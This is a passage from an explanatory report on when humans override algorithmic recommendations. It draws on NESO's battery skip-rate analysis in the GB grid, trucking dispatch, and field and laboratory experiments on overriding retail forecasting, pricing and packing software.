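Most of the fall came between May and December 2025, and the rate then levelled off at around 30%. Dyke's letter to the industry, *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (2026), set a target average of 30% for January to June, and the average for the first five months was just over 30%. NESO currently thinks 21% is the lowest rate possible, according to its *Dispatch Transparency Forum 28 January 2026 Summary and Next Steps* (2026).

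Batteries have had a higher skip rate than the system as a whole. Their skip rate averaged 49% in the first half of 2025 and 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. The rate for pumped storage, which generates power by releasing water pumped uphill earlier, fell from 59% to 49%.

Kirk Wilson and colleagues found that the battery skip rate stayed roughly constant in early 2026, which these averages don't show. Batteries were offering more energy at competitive prices, and engineers accepted more of it but also skipped more. If engineers skip 38 MWh out of 100 one month and 76 out of 200 the next, the rate is 38% both times, but battery owners lose twice as many sales in the second month.

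Battery skip rates may have worsened over the summer. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) reports that batteries offered more than twice as much volume from June to August as a year earlier, but NESO accepted almost exactly the same amount as it had then. Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB* reports that NESO accepted 5% of competitively priced battery offers in August 2026. This figure covers only offers to supply power, and Modo, a commercial analyst, may exclude different volumes than NESO does, so it doesn't imply a 95% skip rate. It also covers a later period than the fall from 49% to 38%, so both findings could be right.

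NESO and its regulator, Ofgem, disagree about how equally the control room treats different technologies. NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) describes skip rates as broadly aligned, except for technologies with very low volumes. Ofgem's *End-scheme assessment of NESO's BP3 performance* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, concludes that NESO did not fully meet expectations, because skips were still numerous and rates still differed between technologies.

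### Hundreds of instructions at once

An engineer who needs 300 MW within minutes could instruct one large gas plant or six 50 MW batteries. The batteries may be cheaper, but sending six instructions by hand takes longer, and the software's cost calculation doesn't include her time. She may reasonably choose the gas plant when she is busy.

NESO introduced the Open Balancing Platform in December 2023 to make this easier. Its bulk dispatch function lets engineers send hundreds of instructions to batteries and small units with one command. According to NESO's *Skip rates*, the daily volume dispatched from batteries rose by 425% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, while the number of instructions to them rose by 1,347%. The average instruction was therefore for much less energy.

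During the year to March 2026, NESO enabled bulk dispatch on the platform, in price order and within network constraints. It also built a new optimizer for the whole country, which is ready to run alongside the older software that advises engineers. In 2025, it assigned an engineer to battery dispatch around the clock and gave the control room a tool that shows skips in near real time and suggests which units to instruct next.

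NESO credits the fall in skip rates to better tools and visibility. This is plausible, but NESO made many changes over the same period and had no second control room for comparison. Growth in battery dispatch is even weaker evidence that engineers became more willing to use batteries, because the number of available batteries also grew.

Engineers have also lacked data on how much energy each battery has left. A battery that can supply 50 MW now may run out in twenty minutes. A change to the grid's rules gives storage owners until 5 November 2026 to start submitting data on how much energy they can deliver or absorb. Some had begun by the summer. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* predicts that the change will improve the use of batteries but gives no estimate of the effect on skips.

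### What skips cost

NESO estimated the cost of skips by subtracting what the cheapest available actions would have cost from what it paid. It then hired the consultancy LCP Delta to repeat the calculation. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) reached exactly the same result, £26.56 million for January to September 2025, or about £2.95 million a month. LCP Delta checked the arithmetic but not the accuracy of NESO's underlying data.

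At that rate, skips of this kind would cost about £35 million a year, only about 1% of NESO's total balancing costs of £3,093 million for the year to March 2026.

LCP Delta thinks the estimate is probably too high, partly because it assumes that engineers know exactly how much energy they will need. It also treats every interval separately, so a battery with 50 MWh left might appear available throughout the evening, although it can sell that energy only once. NESO found that limiting batteries to one full charge and discharge a day reduced the estimated cost by about 25%.

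The estimate, however, leaves out actions taken to deal with limits on how much power the lines can carry. These limits account for about 60% of all balancing costs, so skips among these actions could be expensive. LCP Delta recommends measuring those skips too.

Skips also move money between power companies. In 2024, battery developers complained in an open letter that the control room was ignoring them in favour of costlier gas plants. The cost figures only partly support this complaint. Batteries received about £6.5 million less for supplying power than they would have under the cheapest dispatch, and small gas-engine plants gained £4.1 million across bids and offers. But large combined-cycle gas plants lost £11.2 million, and pumped storage gained the most, at £15.6 million.

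### Twenty-five suspected causes

*Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* presents NESO's root-cause analysis of skips, which finished in April 2026. The researchers collected possible explanations in workshops and by exploring the data, then investigated 25 of them using more than 25 datasets.

They first checked whether each suspected cause rose and fell with skips, either at the same time or after a delay. They then used Granger tests, which check whether the past values of one series help predict another. For instance, if errors in the wind forecast cause skips, knowing about recent errors should improve a prediction of the next skip rate. Finally, they built models that included several suspected causes, to see whether each one's relationship with skips remained after accounting for the others. They compared over 8,000 combinations.

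NESO rated each cause as weak, moderate or strong. The main ratings were as follows.

| Suspected cause | Rating |
|---|---|
| Plants providing mandatory frequency response | Strong |
| Plants with contracts to provide reserve | Strong |
| Dividing plants into control room zones | Strong |
| The older software's dispatch advice | Moderate |
| Characteristics of the Open Balancing Platform | Moderate |
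| Failed communication links with plants | Moderate |
| Errors in wind forecasts | Moderate |
| Keeping spare capacity before the evening peak | Moderate |
| Individual engineers' decisions | Weak |
| Errors in demand forecasts | Weak |
| Difficult conditions on the grid | Weak |
| Limits on how fast plants can change output | Weak |

NESO could rate a cause as strong if it changed the skip rate by more than 2%, affected more than 5% of the volume that engineers skipped or accepted out of price order, or had a correlation above 0.7. A cause rated strong could therefore leave most skips unexplained. NESO used judgement when these measures pointed to different ratings.

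Some ratings also changed during the analysis. In January 2026, NESO rated actions taken to create spare capacity as a moderate cause, but by April it considered the correlation probably spurious and rated the cause weak. The rating for replacing the energy lost when wind farms reduce their output rose from weak to moderate. With so many combinations to compare, some relationships will look convincing by chance. NESO called the results of its models that included several causes inconclusive.

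#### Plants that only look available

Two of the strong causes are partly problems with the measure. A plant that provides frequency response may have to keep some capacity free, so it looks as if engineers skipped it. A battery can also look skipped when NESO has paid for it to stay in reserve in case a power station fails, but using it for something else would defeat the purpose of the reserve.

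NESO has published a version of the rate that excludes frequency response. Kirk Wilson and colleagues announced that from the summer of 2026 it would also exclude units with certain reserve contracts. These changes make the measure fairer, but they can lower the rate even if nothing changes in the control room. Anyone comparing rates from before and after the changes will need to calculate both under the same rules.

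Even with plants under contract excluded, the measure can count a skip when an engineer holds capacity back for later. Suppose a battery has 10 MWh left at 4 p.m. and charges £60 per MWh. Using it instead of a £75 plant would save £150. If the only alternative at 6 p.m. will cost £150 per MWh, holding the battery until then would save £900. An engineer who waits makes the better decision, but still creates a skip at 4 p.m. because the measure assesses each five-minute interval separately. If the evening shortage never comes, she has missed the £150 saving.

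#### Skips that the software recommends

The third strong cause is how the control room divides its work. NESO groups plants into zones such as North, South, Wind, Battery and Pumped Storage. These zones keep the workload manageable and suit the older software, but they don't match the places where the network runs out of capacity.

The skip rate is a poor measure of how closely engineers follow the software, because following a recommendation can cause a skip. Suppose the software recommends taking 10 MWh in the North zone, where the cheapest plant charges £75, while a battery in another zone charges £60. An engineer who follows the recommendation will skip the battery, but she can avoid the skip by overriding the software and using the battery instead.

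NESO lists the zones under "operational discretion", along with the decisions of individual engineers. That is a strange category for them, since the software was designed around the zones and an engineer on shift presumably can't redraw them. NESO plans to monitor the effect of zones as it upgrades the system. Its new national optimizer might help by comparing plants across the whole country.

#### How much depends on the engineer

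Individual decision-making received a weak rating. NESO compared anonymised engineers and found only a weak relationship between skips and total experience. The relationship was moderate for engineers with few shifts in the data, but a few unusual shifts could easily distort those engineers' results.

Human judgement could still have a substantial effect, because comparing engineers reveals only how they differ. If every engineer keeps batteries back before the evening peak, this shared habit could cause many skips without making anyone stand out. NESO assessed keeping spare capacity separately and rated it a moderate cause, with a clear relationship for some units.

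The analysis also doesn't measure how often engineers rejected the software's advice. That would require comparing each recommendation with the instruction that followed. With that comparison, NESO could separate skips the software recommended from those engineers added, and count the skips engineers prevented.

NESO was analysing its own conduct, although the consultancy Baringa helped with machine learning. It had an incentive to blame the measure, because Ofgem assesses its performance and NESO must consider that assessment when setting senior managers' pay. But it also found fault with its own software and zones. Battery owners can check some of its claims because it publishes most of the data behind the skip rate, though contracts prevent it from publishing the data on certain pumped storage services.

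### When the cheapest battery costs more

Taking the cheapest action in every interval can raise the total cost. This happens with batteries in places where the network can't carry away all the available power, such as Scotland on a windy day.

Suppose a battery plans to sell 50 MWh at 5 p.m., which would overload a line. NESO can pay the battery £500 to hold back, or pay a nearby generator £700 to reduce its output. Paying the battery is cheaper, but it still has its 50 MWh and plans to sell them at 6 p.m. NESO pays another £500 then, and again at 7 p.m., for a total of £1,500. Paying the generator at 5 p.m. would have cost only £700, because the battery would have emptied and NESO would not have needed to pay again.

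NESO calls this repetitive re-trading. Kirk Wilson and colleagues estimate that it cost between £58.2 million and £97.9 million in 2025, more than the estimated yearly cost of ordinary skips. They don't accuse battery owners of misbehaving, because selling the energy later is a sensible response to the prices the owners face.

Some engineers pass over the battery in these situations to keep the total cost down, and NESO records their decision as a skip. Like the supermarket managers who ordered early, they are allowing for a cost that the usual rule leaves out. Because only some engineers do this, battery owners can't predict whether the control room will skip their batteries.

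One proposal would replace this discretion with a rule requiring engineers to reduce generator output behind this kind of constraint before turning to storage. Another version would still let NESO pay batteries to charge to absorb surplus wind power. NESO has also considered software that adds the cost of future re-trading to each battery's price, but it says current technology can't predict the market's behaviour in real time. It plans to consult the industry on its shortlist from 29 October 2026.

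### Changing the forecast or the instruction in California

California's grid operator has two ways to override its market software, which roughly match the distinction between input adjustments and output overrides.

An exceptional dispatch is an output override in which an operator manually gives a power plant an instruction that isn't part of the software's solution. The reasons operators log are mostly constraints that the market software doesn't model. For example, the software may leave a coastal town's power plant off because imported power is cheaper. An operator who knows that the town's voltage would fall too low if one line failed can order the plant to start, which costs more but protects the town against that risk.

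Some exceptional dispatches make little difference to cost. If the market price is $50 and the operator calls on a plant offering power at $40, the software might well have used that plant anyway, whereas calling on a plant offering power at $90 clearly departs from price order. The number of manual instructions is therefore a poor measure of their cost.

Operators can instead make a load adjustment, which changes the demand forecast before the software runs. Suppose the forecast for early evening is 30,000 MW, and an operator worries that solar power will fade faster than expected. She adds 1,000 MW, and the software chooses the cheapest mix of plants to supply 31,000 MW.

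She may have wanted only a safety margin, like the planners in the four-company study who entered stock targets as forecasts. If demand turns out to be 30,000 MW, her adjustment would still look like a forecasting error of 1,000 MW. It would be better to compare the cost of the extra capacity with the shortages it prevented than to judge the adjustment by its accuracy.

### Following half of a truck plan

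In a power grid, operators can often replace one plant with another of similar size. A trucking company's decisions are more closely linked, because giving a load to one driver takes it away from the others. Suppose three drivers are free and three loads are waiting. The table shows the miles each driver would drive empty to reach each load.

| Driver | Load 1 | Load 2 | Load 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
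| Dan | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Eve | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Finn | 20 | 90 | 60 |

The optimizer sends Dan to load 2, Eve to load 3 and Finn to load 1, for a total of 70 empty miles. A dispatcher who works down the list and gives each driver the nearest remaining load sends Dan to load 1, Eve to load 2 and Finn to load 3, for a total of 85.

Now suppose the dispatcher follows the recommendation for Dan, then returns to her usual method. Eve gets load 1, Finn has to take load 3, and the total is 100 miles. Following this one recommendation is worse than following none, because sending Dan farther away makes sense only if Finn gets load 1.

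The order of the overrides matters too. If the dispatcher sends Dan to load 1 but follows the original plan for Eve, Finn is left with load 2 and the total is 120 miles. If the software recalculated after the first override, it would send Eve to load 2 and Finn to load 3, for a total of 85 miles. Recalculating can't recover all the lost savings, but it stops the dispatcher from following advice that no longer makes sense. The optimizer could also allow for likely overrides before it recommends anything, as in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model of partial adherence.

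Powell, Towns and Marar (2000) used simulation to study whether an optimal plan keeps its advantage when dispatchers follow only part of it. The plans in their paper, *On the Value of Optimal Myopic Solutions for Dynamic Routing and Scheduling Problems in the Presence of User Noncompliance*, are myopic, meaning they are optimal only for what the company knows at the time. New loads keep arriving, so even a dispatcher who follows every recommendation may later wish she had sent a driver elsewhere. Simulation lets researchers replay the same loads and drivers while changing only how often dispatchers comply.

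*Implementing Real-Time Optimization Models* (Powell and colleagues, 2002) describes a deployment at a trucking company. Dispatchers may know that a driver has to be home by Friday, or that a customer always keeps drivers waiting. An override based on such knowledge can justify driving many extra miles. But a company using the software on real loads can't run the same day again with full compliance for comparison, as it could in a simulation.

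## Field experiments that switched overrides on and off

A firm that makes many similar decisions can estimate what overrides are worth by letting some stand and canceling others at random. Suppose a retailer's software proposes removing a slow-selling water pump from 100 stores, but the buyer wants to keep it in all of them. The firm picks 15 stores at random and removes the pump there anyway, while the other 85 keep it. The 15 stores are the algorithm-only baseline, and the difference in average profit between the two groups estimates what the buyer's decision was worth.

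The draw randomly assigns some stores to keep the pump and others to drop it, so the buyer's reasons for wanting to keep it can't distort the comparison. The result is still only an average across many stores, because no single store can both keep the pump and drop it.

### Vetoes on removing car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) reports an experiment of this kind at an American chain that sells replacement car parts. People whose cars have broken down won't wait for a back order, so the chain has to stock parts in advance. Demand for each part is low, and George Mason University estimates that the industry turns over its stock only about once a year. Shelf space is also scarce. At the car-parts retailer described in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*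 (2024), an average store has room for about 25,000 of nearly half a million different parts.

The chain's software predicted demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and sales histories. It flagged underperforming parts for removal, but buyers vetoed more than half of these removals.

A veto can lose money even if the buyer is right that the part will sell. The chain estimated that holding a part in stock for a year cost 25% of its purchase price. If a store keeps four water pumps that cost $40 each, holding them costs $40 for the year. Selling one pump at a margin of $30 leaves the store $10 worse off, and selling two leaves it $20 better off.

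For 12 months, the chain ignored the vetoes for each part in a random selection of about 15% of stores and honoured them in the rest. The trial involved more than 30,000 parts, but the main analysis used only the roughly 4,400 that the software had flagged in at least 30 stores. Kesavan and Kushwaha found that the vetoes reduced profit on the flagged parts by 5.77%.

The average combines very different results for new and old products. The vetoes raised profit by more than 23% on growth-stage parts, which are new to the market, but lowered it on parts with mature or declining sales, which make up the vast majority of car parts.

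#### What the suppliers knew

New parts have hardly any sales history for software to learn from, and early demand for car parts also bypasses the retailer. While a car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealership, which gets replacement parts from the original manufacturer. If a pump in a two-year-old model tends to fail, dealers may order hundreds of replacements before the retailer sells one. The supplier can see this demand, but the retailer's own data don't show it.

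Buyers can ask suppliers for this sort of news, and in interviews for the study, Kesavan and Kushwaha learned that the two exchange it all the time. This makes their explanation for the 23% gain plausible, but the experiment randomised vetoes rather than conversations, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from what suppliers told buyers.

Suppliers also want their products on the shelf. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research on a large retailer's records, reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding the model when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but did harm when they responded to stakeholder pressure or had the wrong incentives. If suppliers are among those stakeholders, they may give a manager useful news about a new part and unhelpful pressure to keep an old one in the same conversation.

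### Adjusted forecasts for car parts

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports an experiment in which the override came one step earlier, with merchants changing the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm then used to make the decision. The average part was added to about 5 stores and removed from about 21, so the algorithm again seems to have decided which stores should carry what.

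The experiment covered 17,476 SKUs from 96 suppliers, managed by 24 merchants. The algorithm used its own forecast for some SKUs and the merchant's adjusted forecast for the others. Each SKU appears to have been in only one group, whereas the veto experiment had the same part in both. The comparison therefore depends on the groups being alike, and Kesavan and colleagues found no significant differences between them in margins, stock levels, supplier size or the share of growth-stage products.

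Adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. The gain remained in several checks, such as excluding the most extreme 2% of profits, ignoring profit from leftover stock and dropping parts that customers tend to buy together.

#### How good the adjustments were

The merchants met the variance condition for a useful adjustment by a wide margin. Their changes had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance of −2,065 with the software's error, so the error variance changed by

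2,361 − 2 × 2,065 ≈ −1,768

The average change was only 0.32, much smaller than these figures. If merchants had merely been correcting a constant bias, the average change would have been larger and the covariance much weaker, so most of the improvement in accuracy must have come from their knowing which forecasts were wrong.

They also judged the size of their changes well. The best fraction of each adjustment to apply, according to the damping formula, was about 87% (2,065/2,361), and applying that fraction would have reduced the error variance by only about another 37. But the British manufacturers' planners typically overshot when they raised a forecast.

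#### Where the profit came from

Kesavan and colleagues ranked the SKUs by the gross margin each earned in the previous year and divided them into tenths. The profit changes in the table are in standard deviations.

| SKUs, by gross margin | Share of total margin | Profit change from adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth | 61.7% | +0.495 |
| Second | 21.0% | +0.233 |
| Third | 8.5% | +0.071 |
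| Fourth to sixth | 6.2% | No clear change |
| Seventh | 1.5% | −0.041 |
| Eighth | 0.7% | −0.026 |
| Ninth | 0.4% | −0.006 (weak evidence) |
| Lowest | 0.2% | No clear change |

The top two tenths of products account for 97% of the net gain. They also earned 83% of the margin, so there was far more money to gain or lose on them.

The losses in the lower tenths are small in total. Letting merchants adjust only the products above the seventh tenth would have increased the overall gain by about a tenth, or a little less if the pattern is partly luck, since the cut-off could only be picked after seeing the results. But the losses are large relative to what the products earned. Per dollar of margin, adjustments in the seventh and eighth tenths lost roughly three to five times as much as adjustments in the highest tenth gained.

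Merchants probably have more reason to get high-margin products right, yet they adjusted 79% of established low-margin products and 82% of established high-margin ones. If they knew less about the low-margin products or gave them less thought, they would have done better to adjust fewer of them.

New products benefited most from the adjustments, as they had from the vetoes. The mean squared error of forecasts, scaled for the number of stores, fell from 5.98 to 2.35 for growth-stage products and from 2.26 to 2.25 for established ones. Only 521 of the SKUs were in the growth stage.

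The profit gain was also larger for parts from large suppliers than for parts from small ones. Accuracy improved by almost the same amount for both, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. A firm that judged these merchants by forecast error would have seen no reason to treat large suppliers' parts differently.

### Why the two results differ

Planners may do better to adjust an algorithm's inputs than to override its outputs. Suppose a supplier tells a buyer that a water pump will sell better than the software expects. With the extra demand, the pump would earn $20 a year in each of 30 stores but still lose $10 in each of the other 70 where the software recommends removing it. If the buyer vetoes the removal in all 100 stores, the chain loses $100 a year. If she uses the same information to raise the forecast, the algorithm can keep the pump in only the 30 profitable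 stores, for a profit of $600 a year. She could hardly find those 30 by hand among billions of combinations of parts and stores.

The experiments don't isolate this mechanism, because they differ in other ways too. The veto experiment included only parts that the software had flagged as failing, and buyers could override it only to keep a part. The forecast experiment included the chain's most profitable parts, which produced most of the gain and would rarely appear on a removal list. Merchants in that experiment could move forecasts up or down.

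Overrides helped growth-stage products in both experiments, so the results differ only for established parts. Vetoes on mature and declining parts lost money. Adjustments to established parts raised profit on those with above-median margins and had no clear effect on the others. This could mean that adjusting inputs works better than vetoing, or simply that merchants know their profitable established parts well and keep unprofitable ones too long.

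The software and the merchants may also have changed between the two experiments, which probably took place at the same company. The published descriptions don't name the firm, but both experiments involved a chain that sells car parts, and in 2021 George Mason University reported that Kesavan and Kushwaha were working with the first retailer on further experiments about how people and AI could decide jointly. If it was the same company, the merchants might have learned from the earlier result that their vetoes on old parts were losing money, and taken more care with their forecasts.

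A cleaner test would randomly assign similar parts to three groups: one where the algorithm decides alone, one where merchants can adjust its forecast, and one where they can change its decision. The merchants, software and period would have to be the same for all three.

### Price overrides at Zalando

Two experiments in online fashion show how much the choice of overrides to test can matter. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) examines discounts at Zalando, where managers override a pricing algorithm. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

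Each week, Zalando's software forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 levels of discount. An optimizer then chooses the discounts that should maximise profit, given a revenue target. Category managers, who each look after a group of products such as men's outdoor sportswear, can deepen a discount but can't reduce it. They follow fashion closely and may notice that a style is losing popularity before the sales data show it.

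Managers set the same discount for every country. If a coat needs 40% off to sell in Spain but would sell at 10% off in Sweden, a manager who cuts the price by 40% everywhere loses revenue in Sweden. The optimizer can set the two prices separately.

The researchers first ran a 15-day pilot in 12 countries. To limit the commercial risk, they ranked overrides by how much margin the software predicted they would lose compared with its own price, and used only the worst half. They blocked a random selection of these without telling the category managers. They then ran a larger 13-day trial covering about 650,000 products in eight countries, in which they blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality.

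The table shows the effect of blocking overrides, so a rise in profit means the managers' overrides had been lowering it. The columns for the larger trial include only products with an approved override.

| Effect of blocking on | Pilot: worse half of overrides | Larger trial: all overrides | Larger trial: worse half | Larger trial: better half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% | +14% | +14% |
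| Sales | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (unclear) | +10% (unclear) | −32% |

In the larger trial, blocking all overrides gained nothing, and blocking the better half of them cut profit by about a third. The pilot alone would have suggested that managers should stop changing prices. Both trials tested output overrides at one company, by the same sort of manager. The car-parts experiments could therefore have had different results because they included different decisions, even if it made no difference whether people overrode inputs or outputs.

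The 237% figure is hard to interpret because Huelden and colleagues divide the change in profit by the absolute value of the starting profit, which can be negative when deep discounts sell clothes at a loss. Products that went from losing €100 to earning €137 would show a rise of 237%. In the pilot, the better and worse groups of overrides had baseline profits of opposite sign, so one group was losing money. The worse half of the larger trial, chosen by the same ranking as the pilot's sample, gained only 10%, and the true gain may have been zero.

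Two weeks is also a short trial for clothing. When sales fall by half, the unsold coats stay in the warehouse, and Zalando may have to discount them more heavily in March. A longer trial might make the managers' early discounts look better.

#### What the good overrides had in common

Zalando's optimizer works within safety limits set by its builders, such as a maximum weekly price change. These limits protect the firm when a forecast is unreliable, but they sometimes stop the software from choosing a profitable discount. Managers can exceed the limits. Huelden and colleagues believe that the profitable overrides were often discounts that the software's own prediction supported but the limits ruled out.

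If so, the good overrides are weaker evidence of private information than they first appear. The measure that picked them out came from the same software, so it can't be used to identify a manager who is right about a trend the software missed entirely. Zalando might get some of the gain by loosening the limits where the forecasts are reliable. But the limits exist because nobody can be sure in advance which forecasts those are, and a manager's agreement may be a useful second opinion.

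#### When products affect each other

Randomising products creates a problem that the water pump example avoided. If Zalando blocks the discount on one black coat and allows it on another, shoppers may switch to the cheaper coat, and the experiment will exaggerate how many sales Zalando loses by blocking the discount. The researchers reduced this problem by grouping products that shoppers might substitute for each other and assigning each group as a whole to treatment or control.

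Blocking overrides lowered prices by about 0.3% across the full range of products in the larger trial. Huelden and colleagues think the software compensated for the missing discounts by cutting other prices. The result fairly reflects what would happen if Zalando abolished overrides, but part of the effect falls on products no manager had touched.

### Ordering software in convenience stores

Some field experiments change the software and leave people free to override it. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, worked with a chain that introduced ordering recommendations in some stores but not others. The software was simple and forecast demand with a moving average of recent sales.

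Stores with the system reordered earlier and in smaller quantities. For example, a manager who used to order 30 bottles of juice when 5 were left might now order 20 when 10 are left. She is less likely to run out, and her average stock stays about the same because the larger reserve offsets the smaller deliveries. Across the chain, service levels, which measure how reliably stores have products available, improved by 2.9% without extra inventory, and sales and revenue did not fall. Managers also spent 36.5% less time on ordering each day.

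Managers still overrode the recommendations. For popular products, they ordered before the software recommended it or increased the quantity. In interviews, they said they expected a rise in demand that the software hadn't yet detected, which is plausible because a moving average responds slowly to change. They delayed recommended orders for slow sellers because they worried about being left with unsold stock.

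Li and colleagues conclude that such discretion complements a basic algorithm. Xu had given a much less flattering account of the managers in a 2022 talk, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, which appears to describe an earlier stage of the same research. Xu described similar behaviour, with managers delaying some orders, rushing others and inflating quantities, but attributed it to bias. Xu also described a "compliance trap", in which managers followed the software least when it was most accurate.

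At the depot, this would mean the planner rewrites the forecast for water, which sells steadily and the software predicts well, but accepts the forecast for juice because she has no idea how juice will sell. She would be using her judgement where it had the least to add. The mistake is understandable, since steady demand feels easy to predict without help.

The study can't show which account is right because it compares stores that had software and overrides with stores that had no software. The 2.9% is therefore the combined effect of the recommendations and how managers handled them. The managers' early orders may have prevented stockouts that the moving average would have caused, or the stores might have done even better if managers had left the recommendations alone. A third group of stores, where the chain carried out every recommendation unchanged, would show which is true. Li and colleagues'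 comparison also depends on how similar the stores with and without the software were.

### A packing algorithm that expects overrides

Alibaba's change to its recommended box sizes was also a field experiment. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022), Sun and colleagues found that workers departed from the packing instructions for 5.8% of packages, which lengthened packing time.

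In what they call an information deviation, a worker departs from the instruction because she has information the algorithm doesn't, such as that an item can be folded to fit a smaller box. In a complexity deviation, she can't or won't carry out the instruction exactly. An algorithm that fills boxes as tightly as possible may propose an arrangement that works only if every item goes in at the right angle and in the right order. A worker with a queue of parcels may try it and then switch to a bigger box, or take the bigger box straight away.

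Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or a new one, which adjusted the instructions for packages that workers seemed likely to move to a larger box. Among these packages, the switching rate fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing took 4.5% less time.

For 1,000 targeted packages, that means 57 fewer switches. If each package takes a minute to pack, the time saved is 45 minutes. Before the paper came out, Washington University's Olin Business School estimated that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

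The experiment shows that part of the loss from overrides came from making people correct an impractical plan. It doesn't show what would have happened if Alibaba had made workers follow the original instructions, because workers in both groups were free to override. The switching rate also fell partly because of how switches are counted. If the firm recommends a bigger box from the start, a worker who uses it no longer counts as having switched, but the package takes up as much cardboard and van space as before. Some workers would have managed with the smaller box, and in those cases the new instruction wastes material. The time saved is therefore better evidence of improvement than the fall in switching.

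The prediction also left most of the problem unsolved. Workers still moved nearly a quarter of the targeted packages to a larger box, though some may have been right to do so.

In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi reports a field experiment at a company that runs drinks vending machines. Workers were reluctant on average to follow an algorithm's advice about which drinks to stock, but became more willing once the algorithm took their own forecasts into account, a form of input adjustment. Their greater willingness could mean that the advice had improved, or that people prefer advice containing their own opinion, and a firm would want to know which before treating it as a success.

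### Beyond car parts

The car-parts experiments are the best evidence on whether particular overrides make money, but they come from an unusual business. Stock turns over about once a year, so it can take a long time for sales data to show that a new part is in demand, while a supermarket's data may show demand for a new yoghurt within weeks. The warranty system also sends early demand through dealers and manufacturers, which gives buyers information that few other retailers have. I expect the gain on growth-stage products to be smaller where sales data arrive quickly and suppliers know little more than the shop does.

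In the one randomised comparison from consumer goods, Revilla and colleagues found that human involvement improved forecasts most when uncertainty was low, as with established products, whereas the car-parts merchants did best with new ones. They measured accuracy, not profit, and their forecasters may have had no source of news equivalent to the parts suppliers. A firm in another sector can't tell from these results which pattern its planners will follow, but it can ask where they get their news and whether they hear it before it shows up in the sales data.

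The length of a trial also matters. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes an experiment at a pharmacy chain in which local managers received the authority to set prices but began to use it only after two months. They then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. A trial as short as Zalando's would have found no effect there. Zalando's managers were already in the habit of overriding, so taking that power away changed prices at once.

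All of these experiments took place in retailing or its warehouses, where a firm can cancel thousands of small overrides without much danger. A grid operator can't randomly ignore engineers who warn that a line is about to overload. In a factory, cancelling one change to the schedule disturbs the jobs that follow, so the firm would have to randomise whole days or shifts, and would need many of them to separate the effect of the overrides from ordinary variation.

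## Laboratory and classroom experiments

Planners in firms nearly always have information that the software lacks, so it is hard to tell whether they override a recommendation because of that information or for some other reason. In a laboratory, researchers can give participants and the algorithm the same data, so that no one who overrides the algorithm has private information.

### Overriding with nothing to add

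Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested how people respond to a model's errors in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had first watched the model forecast, and seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes, which the researchers called algorithm aversion. Every forecasting program makes errors, so a planner who works with one will see reasons to distrust it even if it is more accurate than she is.

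The same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. It hardly mattered how much they could change, which suggests that they wanted some control over the result, but not necessarily a lot.

Suppose the depot software's forecast is typically off by 10 crates and the planner's own forecast by 25. If she can adjust the software's forecast by up to 5 crates, a typical error will rise to 15 at most, which is still better than her own forecast. But the same limit would let her add only 5 of the 100 extra crates she needs for a street fair. A tight limit suits people who would otherwise abandon a good model and who have no information that the model lacks.

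Later studies found that aversion is far from universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. It also cites experiments from the 1990s in which people preferred a computer's argument to the same argument from a human, even after seeing the computer err. In the paper's own experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as planners usually do. Experienced forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

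People may also underuse good advice because they overrate their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people checking facts with help from AI gave its confident predictions too little weight, more because they overestimated the precision of their own judgement than because they underestimated the AI. If a firm's planners make the same mistake, showing them their own accuracy may help more than showing them the software's.

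### The same share every time

People who do have private information can still use it badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people settle on one level of trust in an algorithm and apply it to every forecast:

final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

They call this naïve advice weighting, because w stays the same whether or not the person knows something valuable.

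Suppose the depot's software forecasts 500 crates of juice for each of two days. On the first day there is a street fair, so the planner raises the forecast to 600, which is what the shops want. On the second day she has no news but feels that trade will be slow, so she lowers the forecast to 440, and the shops want 500.

| Weight on her own forecast | Fair day (demand 600) | Ordinary day (demand 500) |
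|---|---|---|
| 20% on both days | 520 (80 too low) | 488 (12 too low) |
| 50% on both days | 550 (50 too low) | 470 (30 too low) |
| 80% on both days | 580 (20 too low) | 452 (48 too low) |
| 100% for the fair, 0% otherwise | 600 (correct) | 500 (correct) |

A planner who gives the software's recommendation a fixed weight follows it too closely on the day of a fair and not closely enough on an ordinary day. Changing the weight reduces one error but increases the other. Blattberg and Hoch's equal weighting has the same weakness. The planner can often tell which kind of day it is because she knows whether anyone has called her about a fair.

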